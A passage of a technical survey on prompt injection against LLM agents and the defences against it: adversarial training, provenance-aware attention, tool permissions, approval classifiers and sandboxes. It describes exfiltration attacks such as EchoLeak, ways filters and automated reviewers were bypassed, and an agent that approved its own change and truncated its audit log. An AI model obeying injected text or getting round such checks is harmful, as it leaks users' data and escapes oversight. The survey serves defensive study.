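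During training, a second language model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the blank. This attacker tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, is told whether the attack worked, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning favours the replies that pass. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder because the model it tests them on is improving.

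A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Some tasks therefore contain requests that look forbidden but are allowed, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of conflicts it resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its science and mathematics scores barely changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. On OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, its resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, the kind of evidence Nasr and colleagues warn about. On the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%.

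The better evidence comes from 127 paid attackers who could revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 on average, up from 33). With a second copy of the model checking replies, their success rate fell to 7.1%. This is a real improvement, but the tasks came from IH-Challenge and did not involve an agent with a mailbox. When the researchers trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the retrained model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

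### Giving data different embeddings

*ASIDE* marks the source of each token by rotating the embeddings of data tokens. It splits each of these embeddings into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the embeddings of the words in the email keep their relations to one another but point in a different direction from those of the same words in the request. The method adds no parameters, but it requires the harness to label the data tokens, which is easy for an email.

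The researchers converted six existing models and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained unrotated versions with special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. Rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another set from StruQ.

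A model can represent the difference between trusted and untrusted text almost perfectly and still follow instructions in the untrusted text. In Llama 3.1 8B with *ASIDE*, a simple classifier separated instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing. Attacks from the StruQ set still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE's rotation. This result bears on the inseparability argument, which assumes that a model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap.

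The rotation has some causal effect. Giving the injected words instruction embeddings, with everything else unchanged, made the model obey them nearly twice as often. The experiments cover single exchanges, where the line between instruction and data is clear. The line is less clear for an agent, because it reads its own earlier output at every step and some of that output paraphrases the email.

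### Four rings of origin

In *ASIDE*, attention can still draw as heavily on the email as on the request. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and changed the attention step itself. In their Provenance-Aware Transformer, the harness gives every token one of four labels, which they call rings:

- Ring 0 is the developer's or operator's instructions.
- Ring 1 is the model's own earlier output.
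- Ring 2 is the user's input and other content the harness trusts.
- Ring 3 is untrusted content from outside.

The model first adds a list of numbers for the ring to each token's embedding:

$$x_i = e_i + s \cdot o_{r_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the ordinary embedding of the token at position $i$, $r_i$ is the token's ring, and $o_{r_i}$ is the learned origin embedding for that ring. The number $s$ sets the weight of the origin embedding. It starts at 0.1, and training can raise it if later steps would otherwise obscure the origin.

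The ring then affects attention directly. Before a layer sets its attention weights, it computes a score for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. Zhang and colleagues add a term to that score:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i r_j}$$

The fraction is the usual score. The layer computes the lists $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the hidden states at the two positions, and $d$ is the length of each list. $B$ is a table with one entry for each pair of rings. Most entries start at zero, but the entries for when Ring 1 or Ring 2 draws on Ring 3 start at a large negative number, $-\delta$. All layers share the table, and training adjusts it.

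The layer turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Subtracting $\delta$ from a score therefore multiplies that position's exponential by $e^{-\delta}$. The paper does not give the value of $\delta$, but if it were 5, a surveyor's email that would have received 30% of the weight would receive about 0.3%. An attacker who writes the email cannot change its ring.

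Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, mathematics and code to teach the model to work with the new parts. The second uses 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contain injections, to teach it to ignore Ring 3. Skipping the first stage left attack success almost unchanged but made the model much worse at ordinary requests.

On three sets of attacks that differ from the training data, attacks succeeded at most 0.05% of the time for all four models tested. Most of the protection comes from the table of ring pairs. Setting its entries to zero in the finished version of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct raised attack success on a test like the training data from 0.69% to 72.04%, compared with 32.5% for the original model.

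Zhang and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks, GCG and NeuExe, in which the attacker has the model's weights and uses gradients to search for text that works. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, GCG's success rate fell from 50.71% to 1.44%. NeuExe's fell from 47.81% to 0.87% according to the paper's text, but from 48.44% to 1.56% according to its table. Part of the gain came from the training examples alone. In a model with the same second-stage training but no rings, the success rates were 3.19% for GCG and 19.69% for NeuExe.

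These numbers are impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest they tried. They ran no tests with human attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend search, reinforcement learning or people instead, so the white-box tests may have been less demanding than they sound.

A more basic problem is how the training examples assign the rings. Zhang and colleagues inserted an attack into an ordinary passage, then labelled the attack Ring 3 and the passage around it Ring 2. A harness cannot do this for a real email, because it can determine that the email came from outside but not which sentence is malicious. Putting the whole email in Ring 3 means the assistant can hardly see the surveyor's price, while putting it all in Ring 2 gives the injection the same standing as the user.

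The researchers acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate outside content as thoroughly as attacks. They suggest finer labels or a detector that flags suspicious passages, but a detector brings back the weakness that adaptive attackers exploited in the twelve defences. The attack success rate doesn't measure this loss of legitimate content, because a model that ignores the entire email will never follow an instruction in it. They checked usefulness with 805 general requests, which show little about how well the model reads an outside document when its task depends on one.

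A large penalty also does not block attention completely. Whatever gets through can influence the model's output, which is labeled Ring 1, and later tokens can attend to that output without any penalty. An infinite penalty would stop the direct flow, as in the blocked-attention designs exempt from the inseparability theorem, but then the assistant could not read the email.

### How often attacks succeed now

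Commercial models have improved a good deal since the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports results from an indirect injection benchmark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States because Claude models had nearly saturated an older one. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

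| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic makes the best-scoring models and helped build the test, so the ranking deserves some caution, although outside bodies took part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but it also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

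Attack success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

The choice of attacker matters too. Opus 4.8 let through 0.5% of single attempts on the benchmark, but 7.03% in coding tasks against an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. Safeguards cut the 7.03% to 2.09%. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but Nasr and colleagues would predict a gap in this direction.

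*Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) reports a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent in which the attack success rate was 3.70% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards. The safeguards look for injections in what the model reads and review risky actions before they run, so the zero rate applies to the whole product rather than the model alone. The Decoder covers the same result under a hopeful headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, but real attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

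### Why a low rate is not a boundary

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ = 1%, one attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. An attacker who sends 100 emails therefore has a 63% chance of getting past a defence that stops 99% of attempts.

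The weak point in this calculation is independence. Developers' own figures offer a check, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
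| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, especially when there are many attempts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the harder half. The formula will overestimate success when given an average rate whenever scenarios differ like this and the attacker learns nothing from failure.

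However, attackers learn, so their chance of success can rise with repeated attempts. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement-learning attacker failed almost completely at first, found a few partial successes midway through and then quickly refined them into an attack that worked. An estimate of $p$ based on its early failures would have been too low. An attacker may also need hundreds of tries on his own account to find a working attack, but then only one against each victim, until the developer notices and responds.

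A lower success rate still forces attackers to make more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so cutting the rate from 1% to 0.2% raises the average from 100 to 500. Each failure is also a chance for someone to notice the attack and block the sender. Nasr and colleagues similarly think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. A 0.2% rate may be low enough when the attacker is a surveyor who would have to send his client hundreds of odd emails.

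A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts take almost no effort or money. Someone who puts an injection on a popular web page does not need to keep trying the same victim. If 100,000 assistants read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of following the injection, the expected number that follow it is 200, whether or not their failures are independent. How much damage those 200 assistants do depends on what their tools allow.

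## Do tool permissions limit what untrusted text can make an agent do?

A harness can check each tool call against a list of permitted actions before running it. A user might let a mail assistant read her files and send messages but not delete anything, and ordinary code can enforce those limits even if a stranger's email has misled the model. This design assumes that if the user has authorised every tool call, she has authorised the result.

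Suppose the surveyor's email contains a hidden instruction to attach the budget to the reply. The assistant opens the budget file and sends it to the surveyor. Both calls pass the permission check, because the assistant may read the file and the user asked it to write to the surveyor. The surveyor now has the budget, although the user only wanted to tell him whether his quote fits it.

A permission check compares each call with the agent's permissions, which stay the same no matter whose words prompted the call. Kim, Choi and Lee observe that agents by default act as a single principal, one party with one set of privileges (*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, 2025). An outsider who gets text into the context window can therefore use privileges that nobody gave them, which security engineers call privilege escalation.

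An attacker's text can misdirect an agent without containing a hidden command. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds a fake guide, it may install malicious software while doing what the user asked. They call this data injection. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be vulnerable, because the user told it to follow the guide.

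### A deputy with two masters

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

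The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open that file because of the compiler's licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people who had good reason to write there.

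He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one, and the compiler would never use its own permissions to open a file that a user had named.

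Separating authority is harder in a language model than in Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's programmers could find the two places where the compiler wrote a file and attach the right authority to each. A model mixes the user's words and the surveyor's in one computation, so it has no separate places to attach authority. Text in an email can also influence which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what arguments, whereas the compiler's user controlled only a file name.

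Capabilities would partly protect the mail assistant. If the harness gave it only one capability to read the budget and another to write to the surveyor, instructions in the email could not make it open the user's tax returns. But the task requires both capabilities at once, and together they are enough to leak the budget to the surveyor.

### Harmless tools that leak together

Some combinations of tools are riskier than others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

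- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The mail assistant can read private data such as the budget, receives text from strangers, and can send messages. Removing any one of these would prevent a stranger's email from making it leak private data. A developer who reviews the tools one at a time may find each permission reasonable.

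According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route data leaves by. That does not protect people who combine tools from different vendors, since no single vendor sees the whole set. One connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, had all three properties by itself. It could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code, and publish changes.

Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, adds that the task often requires one of the three. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted content, so its operator should remove its access to secrets or to the network. The surveyor request, however, needs all three, so the user can only narrow each one.

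The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that has no access to private data and cannot send messages out can still delete files or give its user a false answer.

A permission check may also miss a leak because the evidence is in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, distinguish local violations, which are visible in a single call, from cumulative ones. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that the transfer breaks the user's instruction.

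Their remedy starts with a record of what each file came from. If an agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, the record satisfies

$$L(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i)$$

where $L(z)$ is the set of sources from which $z$ descends. The new file inherits every source of every input, whether or not the agent copied anything from it. This rule avoids losing track of sensitive data, but it cannot settle the invoice case alone, because a file of legitimate totals also descends from the raw rows. Something still has to judge what the agent did with them. In the researchers' own tests, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

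### Four zones in a browser

Agentic browsers, which have an agent built in, are useful for studying these combinations because they have access to many accounts at once. An ordinary browser applies the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data from another. The agent can bypass this separation by reading a page on one site and using its contents on another.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security consultancy published in January 2026, divides such a browser into four trust zones:

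- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state
- third-party servers, which usually run the model
- browsing origins, meaning the separate websites where the user has private data
- the external network, including sites and documents an attacker controls

It then sorts violations into four classes by how data moves between the zones. Injection puts an outsider's data into the chat. Context-in brings private data from a website into the chat. Reverse context-in lets data from the chat change something on a website or in the browser's records. Context-out puts data from the chat into an external request. The researchers combined these violations in attacks on several browsers.

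| Violations combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Injection | The agent gives the user false information |
| Injection and context-out | The contents of the chat leak |
| Injection, context-in and context-out | Data leaks from accounts where the user is logged in |
| Injection and reverse context-in | The agent logs the user in to the attacker's account, or adds pages to her browsing history |

The third row is Willison's trifecta. The first and last rows show harms that it leaves out. A user who does not notice that she is logged in to the attacker's account may type private information into it.

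The account leaks worked because the agents automatically reused the user's cookies, the small records a website uses to recognise someone who has logged in. The website answered requests that carried valid cookies, much as Tymshare's operating system honoured the compiler's licence. In one test, the attacker did not need to cross between sites. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked the agent to summarise her messages, it leaked contact names and parts of other messages from the same account.

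Restrictions on outgoing requests often didn't help, because the researchers could encode data in requests to services the agent was allowed to contact. They propose limiting the agent's requests based on where everything in the chat came from. This rule is similar to those used in browsers, and ordinary code could enforce it.

The attacks show that these combinations are possible in real browsers, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates. It also does not name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot tell which browsers remain vulnerable.

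### Tool descriptions from strangers

An agent can read untrusted text in the descriptions of its tools, before it opens any email. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The harness requests a list of tools from each MCP server and receives a name, a description and an input format for each one. It normally puts this text in the context window so that the model can choose among the tools.

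A tool's provider writes its name and description. A malicious provider could put instructions for the model in the description, or describe a tool that deletes files as one that tidies them. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies whether names and descriptions fully describe what the tools do.

Misleading tool descriptions can also weaken permissions. A user may want a simple rule, such as letting agents read anything but never spend money. Someone then has to decide which tools spend money, and the tools' descriptions may be the only evidence available.

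Yan measured how well a language model could do this sorting. Three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as read, send, delete or spend. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of those tools, and its main action matched for 90%. It agreed with people 77.8% of the time on what sensitive data a tool handled, and 86.9% of the time on whether the tool affected anything beyond the user's own environment. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical collection might be easier to label. But mislabeling even one dangerous tool as harmless can matter a great deal, because the user's rule then lets the call through.

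The human labellers also relied on the descriptions, without running the tools or inspecting their code, so the 69% measures agreement about what the descriptions claim. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model. Even perfect agreement with the human labels would offer little protection against those, since the labellers would have been deceived too.

### EchoLeak and the tool nobody listed

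In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, largely from Aim's account.

An employee receives the email and later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email lead Copilot to put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. Without the employee clicking on anything, their application tries to load the image, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker.

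Copilot was allowed to read the mailbox and write an answer, but it could not send email. The application's display code communicated externally instead. Someone who checked Copilot's tools against the lethal trifecta could easily have concluded that the third property, the ability to communicate externally, was missing.

Microsoft had put three safeguards in the way, and each depended on an assumption that the attack broke:

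- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- A browser policy limited which sites could supply images, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses for whoever asked.

The last failure involved a second confused deputy. The browser trusted the Microsoft service, which then used its position to contact the attacker.

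Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but only researchers are known to have used it to extract data.

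*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims.

### Coding agents in public repositories

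Public code repositories let anyone file a bug report or propose a change, and some projects have an agent read these submissions before a person does. The agent may have access to the project's secrets, such as passwords for publishing new versions.

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own repositories. Novee works on automated security testing, so it benefits from dramatic findings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) dates the first disclosures to late July 2026 and the full account to the Black Hat security conference in August.

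Anthropic's agent is the clearest case where separately reasonable decisions together caused a leak. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. A command that only reads a file changes nothing, but if its output goes to a public discussion, everyone can read the file.

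Anthropic paid Meged for his findings and patched the flaws, but he found new routes after each patch. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without any connection to his own server. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic released multiple patches and that one flaw received a public vulnerability number, which supports his account that the problem was real. The claim that every patch left the underlying design intact is Meged's own.

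The weak point in OpenAI's Codex was a workspace shared by several stages of a job, where one stage could write information that the next stage loaded as trusted. This is also a failure of composition, because each stage handled its own files properly.

Google's case seems to be a different kind of failure, a plain bug in the ordinary code that should have applied a permission. Help Net Security reports that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did not enforce a restriction its operator had configured. Google had already published an advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates to 24 April and lists at the maximum severity of 10.0. Miggo's copy, *GHSA wpqr 6v78 jr5g*, says that earlier versions automatically trusted the folder they were working in when they ran unattended, even if a stranger had submitted its contents.

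Meged recommends that each component recheck data when using it, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage. The output of a "read-only" command would then be checked again before publication.

### Asking the user

Many harnesses require the user's approval before an agent does anything consequential, because she might catch an action that the permission list allows but she didn't intend. For example, a user who asked for a short reply knows that she never meant to send the budget.

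A user can only judge what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

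Users who see permission prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93% in its coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Many avoid the prompts altogether by switching off permission checks, which are already off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

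A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of requests, though it does not get bored. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

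Tests with planted commands provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual approval. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without some form of fatigue.

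Better approval prompts appear to help. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
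| The arguments, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the new arrangement may not have helped. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The study was small and exploratory, and on average half the requests participants saw were unsafe. Developers who see one dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones will probably do worse.

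Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than the group that reviewed each action, by 20.1 percentage points.

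The problem was usually what people approved, rather than the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The same people would have had to stop an injection, though no outsider was manipulating the agent here.

### Letting another model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to approval fatigue by having a model make approval decisions. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several plans in August. In April, OpenAI described its version in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

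In auto mode, some low-risk actions run without review, and a classifier checks the rest. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes tool outputs and the agent's own explanations. Text in a stranger's email therefore cannot influence the classifier directly. A separate detector scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection.

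This design improves on a fixed list because the classifier can compare a call with what the user asked for. In the surveyor case, it might detect a mismatch between her request for an answer about the quote and the agent's attempt to attach a file. However, the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up.

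In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

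Few people seem to review that carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the 1,053 testers, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. In Yan's study, by contrast, participants who approved each action blocked slightly more excess than the automated reviewer, with each measured against standing rules. The day was short, though, so fatigue had little time to build up.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a narrower role for OpenAI's reviewer, which judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in their illustration, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 it rejected, so only 3 reached the user. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of injections in three attack categories and 90.2% across all categories. They report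 that testers misled the reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared the two products on 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no extra safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provided a better test of a reviewer, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. Automated review reduced that to 5.83%. The reviewer evidently helped, but by less than OpenAI's 99.3% figure might suggest. The attacks and settings differed, though, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

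Both reviewers rely heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), an independent test of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's input contained the instruction to make that call. Anthropic mostly intended this, since users may authorise risky work on their own systems. But if a user pastes a stranger's instructions into the chat, auto mode may treat them as authorised by the user.

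Even a correct refusal blocks only one tool call. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner was unsure whether it still respected the limit. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This returns the decision to the user, even though auto mode was a response to users' fatigue with approving actions.

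## Does a sandbox contain an agent that has been misled?

After a permission check refuses a tool call, an agent can try to get the same result another way. A sandbox limits all of these attempts because its rules apply to the running program, whichever tool call started it. Designers assume these limits hold even after untrusted text has misled the agent.

In Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which is typical, commands can change files only in the current project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains they contact and prompts the user about new ones.

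*SideKernel* (2026), which proposes a new sandbox for Macs, reports that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, though its evidence is anecdotal.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and send data. Sandboxes run on a host machine, and they differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

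An operating-system profile is a set of rules that the kernel applies to an ordinary process. Apple's version for Macs is Seatbelt. Lisichkin (2026) points out in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that a profile only filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. The process still runs on the host, next to the user's other programs.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes. However, all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel affects every one of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes. The tool gVisor reduces this exposure by handling requests in a substitute kernel, which makes programs somewhat slower. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and stripped-down versions called microVMs start fast enough to give every job a separate machine.

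| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system profile | The kernel, and any files and services the rules leave open | Claude Code on a Mac |
| Container | The kernel | Docker containers |
| Container with a substitute kernel | The part of the host's kernel that the substitute relies on | Claude.ai |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and the software that divides it up | Claude Cowork |

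The Anthropic examples come from the company's own overview, which Willison (2026) summarises. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic later moved the agent loop onto the host to improve reliability and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

Stronger separation is also harder to run. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that containers and microVMs need extra privileges, stored system images and time to start, while improvised process controls give weak guarantees. In their design, the kernel enforces every rule that a developer can set in advance. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what happens at run time, and the sandbox can undo changes to files. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock.

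Any sandbox has to be out of the agent's reach. Pirch and colleagues found that none of the four agents they tested met this condition for files, because all four checked file access at the same level of privilege as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code can therefore get past the check. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes a sandbox for coding agents, reports that without the sandbox its own agent could read a private login key, edit the record of approvals to approve its own change, and cut short the audit log.

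### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox checks each request against its rules, which do not include the user's purpose. In the surveyor example, the sandbox confines the few lines of code that add up the figures. The harness sends email by a separate route, so the sandbox does not check a message with the budget attached. The code inside could also write wrong totals into the budget, and a sandbox that lets the assistant edit that file would allow this.

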